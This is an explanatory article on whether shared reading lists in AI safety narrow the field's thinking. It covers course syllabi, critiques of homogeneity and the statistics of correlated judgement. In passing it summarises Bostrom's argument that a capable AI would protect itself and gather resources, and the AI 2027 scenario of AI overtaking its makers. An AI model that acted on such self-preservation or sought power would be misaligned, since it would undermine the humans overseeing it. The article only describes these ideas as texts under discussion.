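# Intellectual diversity in AI safety and the effect of shared reading lists

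## What is the worry about shared reading lists in AI safety?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially severe harm from very capable systems. It includes alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Newcomers to AI safety often start with the same few books, blog posts and course units. These form a reading list, which here means any set of texts, official or not, that others expect a newcomer to know. Since at least 2020, critics, many of them inside the field, have argued that this shared reading reduces the field's intellectual diversity, meaning the variety of assumptions, methods and conclusions that people bring to a question. If they are right, agreement among AI safety researchers is weaker evidence than it looks. Defenders answer that a young field needs common training to keep newcomers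 from repeating old mistakes.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple account: a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find this account appealing but argue that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk about their work. This matters for reading lists because someone who studies biased hiring software is trying to reduce harm from AI, yet may never have read the books that others treat as basic and may not use the label "AI safety" at all.

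### The groups and the ways in

Much of AI safety grew out of the rationalist community, which formed around online writing about how to reason better, and effective altruism, an overlapping movement about doing the most good with limited money and time. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the news outlet Transformer traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a rationalist writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers credit his essays and his very long Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into the field. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the thought experiment of a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI far more capable than people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an AI safety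 centre at Berkeley in 2016.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now employ safety teams. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research work outside the companies, and another, METR, evaluates the companies' most advanced models. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that academics mostly dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until recently, though computer science departments now have plenty of students who want to work on it. Campaign groups such as PauseAI press governments to halt development of the most advanced AI. These people follow different research agendas, each with its own view of the problem and its own planned steps. But many of them know each other, and many depend on the same few funders. Since January 2024, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, has put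 more than $205 million into groups that work on advanced AI.

For years, people usually entered AI safety through an online forum. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes the rationalist forum LessWrong as the place to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously in the 2010s, before the mainstream did. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual or economic work people do, though surveys define it differently. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group while still at the payments company Stripe.

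Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted by other members. Ahmed and colleagues think many real careers resemble this one. They call the result an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and say it operates through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They distinguish it from the "AI ethics" community, which emphasizes well-documented harms that AI causes today.

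Short courses have since become a second way into the field. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, ran its first AI safety course for 400 participants in 2022, and reports having trained more than 10,000 people by 2026. Its alumni work at organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Unlike forum readers, who choose what to read, course participants are all given the same texts in the same order.

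### The argument, premise by premise

On 22 July 2020, a member of the effective altruism movement described the worry in a short post on the movement's forum. The member wrote that people in AI safety tend to think an outsider is not worth arguing with until that person has absorbed the basic premises, which in practice means reading *Superintelligence* and a fair amount of Yudkowsky. This is understandable, since it is tiresome to explain repeatedly why one cannot simply unplug a dangerous machine. The post was only one person's impression, but some of the field's institutions work in a similar way. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a writer must first win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. Transformer reports that the moderators do not accept a professional job in alignment as enough.

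Expecting newcomers to read the same texts would make the field more homogeneous in two ways. The first is a selection effect, in which people who find the texts unconvincing may go elsewhere. The second is that the reading may change how those who stay think. For example, someone may first learn about the subject through the idea of "foom", in which a self-improving AI climbs very rapidly from modest ability to overwhelming ability. They may reject that idea but still think about the problem in its terms, while someone who had never met it would have started somewhere else.

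The argument depends most on the next premise, that people with a similar intellectual pedigree make correlated errors, which are mistakes people tend to make together because they share a source, a method or an assumption. If ten clerks add up a column separately and get the same total, it is probably right, but if they all copied one figure from a misprinted table, their agreement shows only that they used the same table. An observer who wants to learn from a group's agreement therefore needs to know each member's independent impression, which is what that member would believe from the arguments they have examined, leaving out what others believe. Deference, the habit of adopting a view because someone trusted holds it, hides those impressions. In the extreme case it produces an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and later choices add no new information. Even without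 deference, people who share a reading list can check every argument on it carefully and still miss the same thing, because none of the texts raised it. The post gave a possible example, Ben Garfinkel's complaint that classic arguments conflated a jump to AGI with a jump from AGI to superintelligence.

Every science trains its students on common texts, and people who ignore those texts usually get things wrong. The last premise is meant to explain why shared reading is more worrying in AI safety. On this view, the field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has not yet agreed on its basic questions, methods and standards of success. It also has few testable facts. In physics, an experiment sooner or later exposes a bad assumption in the textbook. In the AI safety of 2020, progress on the foundations often consisted of somebody describing a way that AI might develop and others finding the description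 persuasive, with no way to test whether it was wrong.

This premise is weaker than it was. METR and others now test very capable models, and some claims that were speculative in 2020 can be publicly shown to be false. The premise holds up better for claims about systems that nobody has built yet, which the founding texts are mostly about.

The post concluded by suggesting an experiment in which some able economists, evolutionary biologists, philosophers or machine learning researchers think the problem through before they learn the established concepts, to see what they produce. It also suggested that people in the field discuss their ideas with someone they respect who has not read much of the canon. It did not call for discarding the canon, and it admitted that skipping the reading has drawbacks.

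### The first replies

Several people disputed this description of the field. One pointed out that many active researchers, perhaps most, know Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views but accept only parts of them. That person's examples were Russell, Dario Amodei (now chief executive of Anthropic), Paul Christiano, and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. On this account, researchers don't have to agree with the two writers to enter the field.

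Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, replied that he doubted the argument's assumption that the field was so much of a monoculture, because he had started on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence* and knew of MIRI but did not like its approach. In 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, an alignment research organisation.

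Irving said the different route had given him tools and intuitions, namely a feel for numerical algorithms, for how a method should behave when every step carries a small error, and for how to build toy models of that situation. His background therefore brought something the canon lacked. But he thought that many of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's intuitions could easily be repaired to work in his setting, and he disagreed with some of the recent negativity about the classic arguments. He also spent little time alone with his own views, because he began thinking about the subject in detail when he started working with Christiano and others in the field, and he learned a great deal from them.

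Irving's case shows that a person could reach the top of the field without the standard reading. It is poor evidence that outsiders who think independently arrive at the same conclusions, since he formed his among insiders, and it is only one case. His questioner suspected that people like him were rare, but admitted this was a subjective impression. Irving answered that part of his job was to produce more of them.

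### From reading lists to whole communities

A week before the argument about reading appeared, another member of the movement had published a broader objection on the same forum, aimed at "value-alignment" among effective altruists, which means sharing the movement's values and is unrelated to aligning AI. The writer argued that in the short run, a group that already agrees on goals, methods and manners spends little time on argument and reaches its next target quickly. In the long run, the same agreement does harm because it makes the group less able to notice that it has picked the wrong target. Leaders fund and hire people who think as they do, those who would have objected leave or never apply, and some assumptions go unexamined because nobody present recognises them as assumptions. The case rested largely on one person's experience between 2015 and 2020, and the writer admitted that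 there was little data on how alike members' thinking was.

Some replies accepted that shared reading lists make people's views more alike but disputed that this is harmful. One reader argued that effective altruists would need to be far more varied if they were about to settle the future of humanity, but that they can reasonably want efficiency if they are closer to an interest group that speaks up for future people. Another compared the movement to a start-up, for which being slow can be more dangerous than being wrong. The disagreement then depends largely on how urgent one thinks the risk from AI is, which is one of the beliefs that people may not have formed independently.

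About ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), took this criticism further in *Doing EA Better*, a post of January 2023. The following month they reissued part of it as "We are incredibly homogenous". They argued that people in the movement use "value-aligned" to mean much more than wanting to do good. The term also implies a set of views and habits that includes utilitarian ethics, a priority on the far future, rationalist reasoning and a particular approach to existential risk. They described the average member as a white man in his twenties or thirties, from an elite university, who spent time on LessWrong as a teenager and follows a narrow range of blogs and podcasts. They gave reading a small part in this homogeneity and put more of the blame on hiring, university recruitment and above all money,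 since people who depend on a few connected funders may keep their deeper criticisms to themselves. Their main example was a paper by Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticised some of the movement's approaches to existential risk. According to the post, senior figures tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. The writers acknowledged that some of their claims came from personal experience and had no citations.

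Transformer's article on insularity applied the charge directly to AI safety. It said that researchers and funders live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, where groupthink can pass for truth. The article also reported a reason for favoring acquaintances. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, said that strangers take more work to assess. Krueger had asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, and one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That is a good reason to skip a slow review process, but researchers who work this way will seldom hear from a stranger that an assumption is wrong.

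A more recent paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), assumes that monoculture is a risk and proposes a remedy that does not change what researchers read. Researchers would have to document their claims, share their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their own work, so that outsiders could check and challenge it even if the community remained close-knit.

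### Four kinds of sameness

Critics who call AI safety homogeneous may mean that its members share conclusions, a framing, errors, or a demographic profile. Evidence for one of these claims is often used to support another.

People share a conclusion when they give the same answer to a question, for example that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Such agreement is not a problem in itself. Chemists agree about the periodic table because the evidence for it is strong.

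Researchers can share a framing, meaning the questions they ask and the terms they use, while disagreeing about the answers. For example, two researchers can argue for years about how fast AI will go from human level to far beyond it, while both assume that "human level" is a single point that a system crosses. A survey would record them as disagreeing. One reply to the worry about shared reading is that leading researchers accept only parts of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but rejecting some of their conclusions doesn't settle whether those researchers adopted their questions.

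Of the four, shared errors do the damage. They are also the hardest to observe, because when everyone in a group makes the same mistake, nobody points it out. Even people who reach opposite conclusions can share an error. An optimist and a pessimist, for example, may both rely on the same wrong estimate of the human brain's computing power. A common framing probably makes shared errors more likely, but a group can share a sound framing.

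Demographic sameness is the easiest kind to count and gets the most attention. The Effective Altruism Forum's index of posts on *Diversity and inclusion* goes back to 2013, and most of the posts concern gender, ethnicity, nationality and language. Demographics and ideas have some connection. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) reviews research on groups whose members differ in social identity (which here includes academic discipline). Members of such groups may bring different knowledge and ways of thinking, and the group may exchange and examine its information more thoroughly. Socially uniform groups also put more pressure on their members to conform. But the benefits of diversity depend on the task, on who talks to whom and on the organisation's culture, so a group's demographics are an uncertain guide to how varied its thinking is. For example, a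 cohort from six continents can all read the same syllabus, while two Englishmen of the same age may have read nothing in common if one is an evolutionary biologist and the other a tax lawyer.

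## What do newcomers to AI safety read, and who chooses it?

For most of the 2010s, newcomers found their reading through forums and friends rather than assigned lists, and those sources tended to recommend the same two works. Yudkowsky's Sequences are a very long series of blog essays, most of them from 2006 to 2009, about evidence, bias and belief, with AI as a recurring subject. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a more formally argued book. In its seventh chapter, which courses later assigned on its own, Bostrom argues that almost any goal would give a very capable AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

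Both works are long, and people soon wrote shorter guides. In *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2016) chose texts for relevance and brevity. The picks for general readers included "The AI Revolution", a 2015 illustrated essay by the blogger Tim Urban that draws heavily on Bostrom. The essay is still in use.

### One person's syllabus

The Cambridge reading groups that became BlueDot replaced browsing with a course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, designed its curriculum. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, Ngo (2021) reported around 150 participants and 25 facilitators in the latest round. Groups of four to six people met for 90 minutes a week and spent roughly half the course on the reasons to worry about AGI and half on proposed technical solutions.

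The 2021 outline lists 27 core readings for its seven weeks of discussion, not counting some alternatives on one technique. Five people wrote or led 13 of them: Paul Christiano four, Evan Hubinger three, and Bostrom, Nate Soares and Luke Muehlhauser two each. Hubinger, Soares and Muehlhauser have all worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, although Yudkowsky wrote none of the 27. No core reading set out to show that the risk was exaggerated.

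Ngo had moved "Will humans build goal-directed agents?" from the required to the optional readings. A reader of Ngo's post did not mind losing it, but pointed out that all the required texts for that week now took for granted that AGI would have large-scale goals. Before joining the course's first round, this reader had thought that such goals followed automatically from the way people train AI, and only one of Ngo's own essays had shown otherwise. Ngo agreed that the question was important and added part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that discusses it. About a year later, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* listed Carlsmith's report as optional too, and included a newer paper of Ngo's among that week's required texts.

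The episode shows how a reading list can pass on a framing unintentionally. Participants who read only the required texts could have finished the week without learning that the assumption was open to dispute. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi has complained more generally that the course reflects its author's framing. But Ngo's later version also prompted groups to discuss how the central hypothesis about AGI might be false.

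Other groups then copied the syllabus. One *Technical AI Safety Reading List* gives all credit to the Cambridge organisers. In Toronto, the student group TAISI (2025) describes its curriculum as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course. At MIT, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) keeps part of the original name and several of the original topics, including inner and outer alignment, but adds newer ones such as liability law and tests for whether a model knows it is being evaluated. Copying saves volunteers a great deal of work, but it can also make it look as if many groups chose the same texts independently when one group chose them and the others copied its list.

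The texts have changed more than this history might suggest. The unit *Artificial General Intelligence* in BlueDot's 2023 course still used Soares's "Four Background Claims" and Ngo's "AGI Safety From First Principles". Earlier in 2026, BlueDot's entry course had units called *Racing to a Better Future*, *Drivers of AI Progress*, *Pathways to Harm* and *Defence in Depth*. Ten parts of those units contained 27 different required readings, none of which was among the 27 in Ngo's core. Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" remained as an optional text, and Urban's essay from the 2016 guide was required.

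Some of this turnover occurred because the subject changed. Ngo's course was mainly technical, while BlueDot's entry course is about strategy. But the required reading in BlueDot's technical course has also changed. Its opening unit, *The technical challenge with AI*, requires an essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that Ngo had listed as optional, and again makes Christiano's essay optional. People who entered the field in 2021 have therefore read largely different things from those who entered in 2026, which should make errors somewhat less correlated between the two cohorts than within each one.

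### Who chooses now

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is a free 25-hour course. Participants spend about three hours reading and writing for each of five units, then discuss it for two hours in groups of around eight. BlueDot now reports having trained 12,000 people across all its courses, up from the just over 5,000 it reported earlier. These totals don't show how many people finished any particular course.

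BlueDot Impact staff spoke to more than 50 AI safety experts before redesigning the organisation's courses. The experts disagreed widely about strategy. Those most worried about malicious users leaned towards government control over who trains and deploys AI, while those most worried about concentrated power leaned towards decentralised development and a more resilient society. BlueDot therefore heard a range of views, but only from people already in the field.

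The choice of texts matters partly because the course leads to jobs. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* calls BlueDot's courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". Staff look for promising participants during the course, introduce them to hiring managers and fund some of their projects.

Redwood Research made its *AI Futurism Reading List* for a much smaller group, the fellows on a strategy programme it ran in 2026. The list covers four weeks at just under eight hours a week, with a long optional section. The staff member who compiled it calls the selection "opinionated" and says it favours ideas that people at Redwood regularly use. Of about 50 recommended readings, 20 are about AI control, Redwood's own research agenda of keeping AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are working against their makers. Redwood encourages readers to ask whether they agree with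 each text and how its predictions have fared.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025. In *CS 2881R*, Barak (2025) disclosed his OpenAI job as a possible conflict of interest and told students that he would count it a success if they went on to work in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. The course had 13 lectures and required mathematical maturity and a background in machine learning. Applicants also had to reproduce an AI safety experiment, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Of the 65 students, 44 completed the course evaluation (Harvard, 2025). They gave the course an average overall rating of 4.43, compared with 3.99 for the department.

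Barak relied heavily on guest lecturers. Of the ten named in the schedule, four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic, and one each at Google DeepMind, Redwood and Apollo Research. None came from another university. Although the course was taught at Harvard, outside the field's usual institutions, its students heard from many of the same organisations that hire BlueDot's alumni.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks directs, instead published a textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, that analyses AI safety with concepts from existing research fields, according to the course directory *Self study*. Hendrycks's earlier course also drew on other fields. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* explains that the course's section on hazard analysis borrows from systems safety, a set of general lessons that engineers have applied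 in many industries. According to the announcement, experience from information security and defence is a good starting point for AI because those fields also have to deal with capable adversaries.

### What the lists have in common

Barak lists about 35 readings for three of his lectures, on model training, self-improving AI and deception. The table compares them with Ngo's 2021 core, Redwood's list and the BlueDot readings of earlier in 2026. A dash means the text is absent from those readings.

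| Text | Ngo, 2021 | BlueDot | Redwood | Barak, three lectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) | core | optional | recommended | – |
| "Constitutional AI" (2022) | – | optional | optional | required |
| "Scheming AIs" (2023) | – | – | recommended | listed |
| "Situational Awareness" (2024) | – | required, in part | recommended, in part | – |
| "AI 2027" (2025) | – | required, as a summary | recommended | – |
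| "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) | – | required | optional | – |
| "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) | – | required, as a summary | optional | – |
| "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" (2025) | – | – | recommended | required |

Most of the shared texts are recent, and several come from a small circle of writers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, wrote or co-wrote five of the 13 items that Barak listed for the lecture on self-improving AI. Three of those five are also on Redwood's list, and Davidson also co-wrote "AI-Enabled Coups". Davidson's prominence resembles Christiano's in 2021. If this work contains a mistake about how quickly AI could speed up its own development, a Harvard student and a Redwood fellow may both have learned it, even though their teachers chose the texts separately.

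The share of readings from outside the field depends on where one draws the boundary. Many of Barak's readings are ordinary machine learning papers, and one is by three economists who study growth. BlueDot has assigned a paper from RAND, an American policy research institute. Only three of Redwood's recommended readings plainly come from outside the field: two pieces from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and a White House summary. Its optional readings include chapters from two books by Thomas Schelling, the economist who analysed nuclear deterrence. Redwood lists them under "Trading with AIs", to help with a question the field had already posed.

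All three organisers' reading lists include writers who disagree with them. BlueDot required "Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology", written jointly by people from both camps. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did. BlueDot's optional texts included "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", and its newest course outline has a part called "Examining the objections". Barak listed "The Case Against the Singularity" and a later essay in which the same writer warns against underestimating exponential progress. Redwood Research offers a section of "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong" as optional reading.

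Most of these dissenters dispute the field's answers about how fast AI will advance or how likely it is to turn against people. Writers from the AI ethics community, who think the field studies the wrong harms, hardly appear. The only recommended reading that Redwood labels a counterargument is "The Case Against AI Control Research", by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who accepts that AI could be catastrophic but thinks control addresses too little of the danger. A student who reads all of this will learn that insiders disagree, but will get much less practice in questioning how those insiders frame the debate.

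### How ideas spread beyond courses

People also meet these ideas outside courses. In an article in the journal *First Monday*, Ahmed and colleagues asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain the AI safety community. They traced the community's central ideas to effective altruism and the study of existential risk, then examined four places where its members develop and share these ideas.

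Through online community-building, newcomers find the arguments for AI safety on forums, and career advisers help those who agree plan jobs in the field. Forecasting gives newcomers estimates of when powerful AI may arrive. Research papers turn the community's moral concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the organisers have already framed. Community-building, forecasting, research and prizes reinforce one another, since someone persuaded by a forecast may later write the papers that the next newcomer reads.

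Ahmed and colleagues also stress the role of money. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to many organisations and people in these communities. The fund collapsed within a year, along with Bankman-Fried's exchange, but the community kept its influence because its members had already spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

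The study is better evidence about the channels than about their effects. It did not measure whether participants' views became more alike, and it deliberately left out neighbouring communities, so it cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or academic economics. It also appeared in an openly critical special issue. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press podcast about the issue, the presenter quotes a passage saying that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. The study's description of the field may still be accurate, and much of it matches what the field's own organisers say about their work. At Princeton, Ahmed presented the study alongside a second project, on the daily work of alignment researchers, which could show more directly how people use what they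 have read.

The community did not respond to the study in much depth. One early reader from the rationalist community complained that the introduction was hard to read and the main finding hard to locate.

### What a critic would add

The blog essay *If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training* (April 2026) proposes additions to the classics that it assumes people will read anyway. Those classics include Yudkowsky's "A List of Lethalities", which gives reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and excerpts from Bostrom. The blogger favoured additions that were ahead of their time or "not downstream of the AI safety community".

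The essay names six things that reading lists lack or treat too thinly:

- Hands-on experience. Newcomers should spend about 20 hours using a leading model for real work and keep a log of every surprise and failure.
- Habits for avoiding self-deception, for which the essay suggests Carl Sagan, or Richard Feynman's lecture on "cargo cult science".
- The failure of complex systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that tightly connected systems can fail in ways that better engineering will not prevent.
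- Incentives and bad metrics. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how officials damaged what they governed by simplifying it in order to measure it.
- Game theory, especially Schelling and Robert Axelrod on how rivals come to cooperate.
- Concrete ideas about governance, such as Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that manage shared resources without either privatising them or submitting to central control.

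The essay also calls many AI safety researchers "desperately naive" about power. The readings it recommends as a remedy include C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* and a 1987 letter by the mathematician Bill Thurston on how military funding influences pure mathematics. Lewis warns that a few people who completely understood human psychology could control all later generations.

These are one blogger's opinions, and current courses already fill some of the gaps. Students in Barak's course ran experiments throughout the term, Hendrycks taught systems safety, and Redwood lists three chapters of the Schelling book that the essay recommends. The essay's picture of the canon also looks a little dated. Redwood's list doesn't include "A List of Lethalities", and neither do the required readings counted in BlueDot's entry course. BlueDot used it in a more advanced unit, *Further Understanding the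 Alignment Problem*, together with Christiano's reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". The complaint is most accurate for Perrow, Scott and Ostrom, who studied how institutions fail or succeed without AI in mind. None of the BlueDot, Redwood or Harvard readings compared above include their books.

One reader objected that such books would not help anyone solve technical alignment. This reader saw the use of mathematics and a security mindset but not of reading about governance, and thought the remaining task was to persuade decision-makers to adopt the solution. But the essay does connect Scott's book to technical work. It recommends the book partly as a warning against simplified metrics and against fixing only the problems that developers can see, and gives the common method of training models on human feedback as an example.

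## Why would correlated views make a group's judgement worse?

Groups often judge better than their members because different people make different mistakes, and some of those mistakes cancel out. When members tend to make the same mistakes, fewer cancel out and the group loses some of its advantage. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have worked out how large this loss is for groups that vote, groups that average their estimates, people who copy one another, and researchers who choose what to study.

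### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result is a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others, and p is more than one half. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If p is 60%, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time.

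The theorem also implies that a majority can be less reliable than its members. If each of the 101 voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The majority's reliability also depends on how ability is distributed among the voters. *More, better or different?*, a 2024 paper on jury theorems, discusses juries of three whose members are right 70% of the time on average. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two members are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, the average is the same but the majority is always right.

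Real groups break the independence condition more often than any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns against assuming that votes are independent just because voters didn't see each other's. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts, methods and hypotheses. These common causes push their votes in the same direction. If one voter is wrong, the shared material is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

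Suppose 101 people learned a subject from the same reading list. On a given question, the list has a three in four chance of being sound, in which case each reader is right 70% of the time, and a one in four chance of being misleading, in which case each is right 30% of the time. On average, each person is right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's example. But the majority is almost always right when the list is sound and almost always wrong when it misleads, so it is right about 75% of the time, instead of the 98% it would reach if they judged independently. A million readers of the list would do no better than eleven independent people who are each right 60% of the time.

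In this example, the correlation between one reader being right and another being right is only about 0.125, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The readers would not look like a monoculture, because about 30% of them dissent from the majority whether the list is sound or not. An outsider therefore could not tell from a 70 to 31 split whether the list was sound.

A newer version of the theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, covers this case. It assumes that voters are independent once the common causes of their votes are held fixed, and that those causes help more often than they mislead. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the shared evidence supports the correct answer, plus half the probability that it supports neither answer. Adding members makes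 a group better at interpreting the evidence but doesn't improve the evidence itself.

### How many independent people is a hundred worth?

The same limit appears when people estimate a number, such as the year in which some technology will arrive, and the group averages their answers. Let s² be the variance of one person's error, a measure of how widely it scatters, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two people. The variance of the average of n people's errors is then

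s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

This follows from adding up the errors. The variance of the total contains n terms of size s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the formula. As n grows, the term divided by n shrinks towards zero, leaving rs².

The average of m independent people's estimates would have a variance of s²/m. Setting this equal to the variance for n correlated people gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the number of independent people the group is equivalent to. For 100 people whose errors correlate at 0.2, m is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. However many people join, m never exceeds 1/r, which here is 5.

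| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 people | Worth of 100 people | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived results of this kind for people who consult several experts. The formula leaves out any shared bias. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, gives a fuller version in his lecture slides, which adds the squared bias to the scatter. If every forecaster in a group tends to be ten years too early, their average will also be about ten years too early, even if their other errors are unrelated.

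Deference is one source of correlation. In a standard model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this model into ordinary correlations so results about one can be applied to the other. In the simplest case, where the leader is no better than anyone else, two followers who each copy half the time will both copy a quarter of the time, so their correlation is 0.25. A group of such followers, however large, is then equivalent to at most four independent people.

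People's judgements can be highly correlated even when nobody copies anyone else. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled experts who each form a judgement by weighing several pieces of information. In their model, experts agree more when they weight the pieces similarly and when the pieces are correlated. Two people who read different texts can therefore reach the same mistaken view if both texts relied on one earlier source. This matters for AI safety because several courses copied one syllabus and others assign different works by the same few writers.

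In the same model, random error lowers the correlation between experts. A group's views could become less correlated because its members had become careless, which would not improve its judgement.

Broomell and Budescu also collected correlations from earlier studies. In one, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five figures, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, the thirteen would be worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. The correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts, 0.82 to 0.96 among economic modellers and 0.84 to 0.97 among sports forecasters. But these are correlations between the experts' judgements, and it is correlation between their errors that makes a group's judgement worse. Two excellent weather forecasters will agree on most days because both are right. High agreement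 among experts therefore doesn't show how much independent evidence they provide unless we also know how often they are wrong together.

Teams of AI models allow a more controlled test, since an experimenter can switch communication on and off. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave teams of up to 30 small language models sets of hard questions and measured how varied their answers were. On mathematics problems, 30 copies of one model gave answers about as varied as those of six independent models when each copy worked alone, but only as varied as those of 1.8 independent models when the copies debated. Individual models corrected more answers than they spoiled during debate, but the team did no better than one whose members had revised their answers alone. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before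 debating, so debate could do little to reduce the variety of their answers.

Of the remedies tested, only mixing models from different developers removed the ceiling on the variety of answers; changing how the models communicated did not. People who share a syllabus differ from one another far more than copies of one model do, so the experiment's numbers do not apply to them. But the experiment does show that shared training alone can produce nearly all of the correlation, and that keeping a group's members apart afterwards then helps little.

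A consensus is also weaker evidence when the views behind it are correlated. Suppose two forecasters think an event is as likely as not, and then each finds evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. If their evidence is independent, someone who knew all of it should put the probability at about 84%. If they both read the same article, the probability should stay at 70%. In Satopää's statistical model of larger groups, how far one should push an average forecast towards 0 or 100% depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. When many AI safety researchers report a similar probability of catastrophe, an observer who treats their estimates as independent will be too confident.

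### Does a wider spread of guesses help?

People who argue for diversity often cite an equation that Page calls the diversity prediction theorem:

group error = average individual error − spread of guesses.

The group's guess is the average of its members' guesses. The group's error is the squared distance from that guess to the truth, and the average individual error is the mean squared distance from the members' guesses to the truth. The spread is the mean squared distance from the members' guesses to the group's guess.

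Suppose the true value is 20 and three people guess 10, 20 and 36. Their average guess is 22, so the group's squared error is 2², or 4. The individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 256, which average 118.67. The guesses differ from 22 by 12, 2 and 14. The squares of these differences are 144, 4 and 196, and their average, 114.67, is the spread. The group's squared error always equals the average individual squared error minus the spread, which here is 118.67 − 114.67 = 4.

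Under the equation, adding diversity would reduce a group's error if the average individual error stayed the same. But changing a guess usually changes both the spread and the average individual error. If the person who guessed 36 had guessed 50, the spread would have risen from 114.67 to 288.89, but the average individual error would have risen by more, from 118.67 to 333.33. The group error would therefore have gone up from 4 to 44.44. Three people who guessed 19, 20 and 21 would have had almost no spread and no group error.

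The equation is an identity, so it holds for any numbers. The LessWrong essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* points out that it would still hold if one weighed the experts and treated their weights as predictions of the oil price. The equation therefore cannot show that hiring different people will improve a group's predictions.

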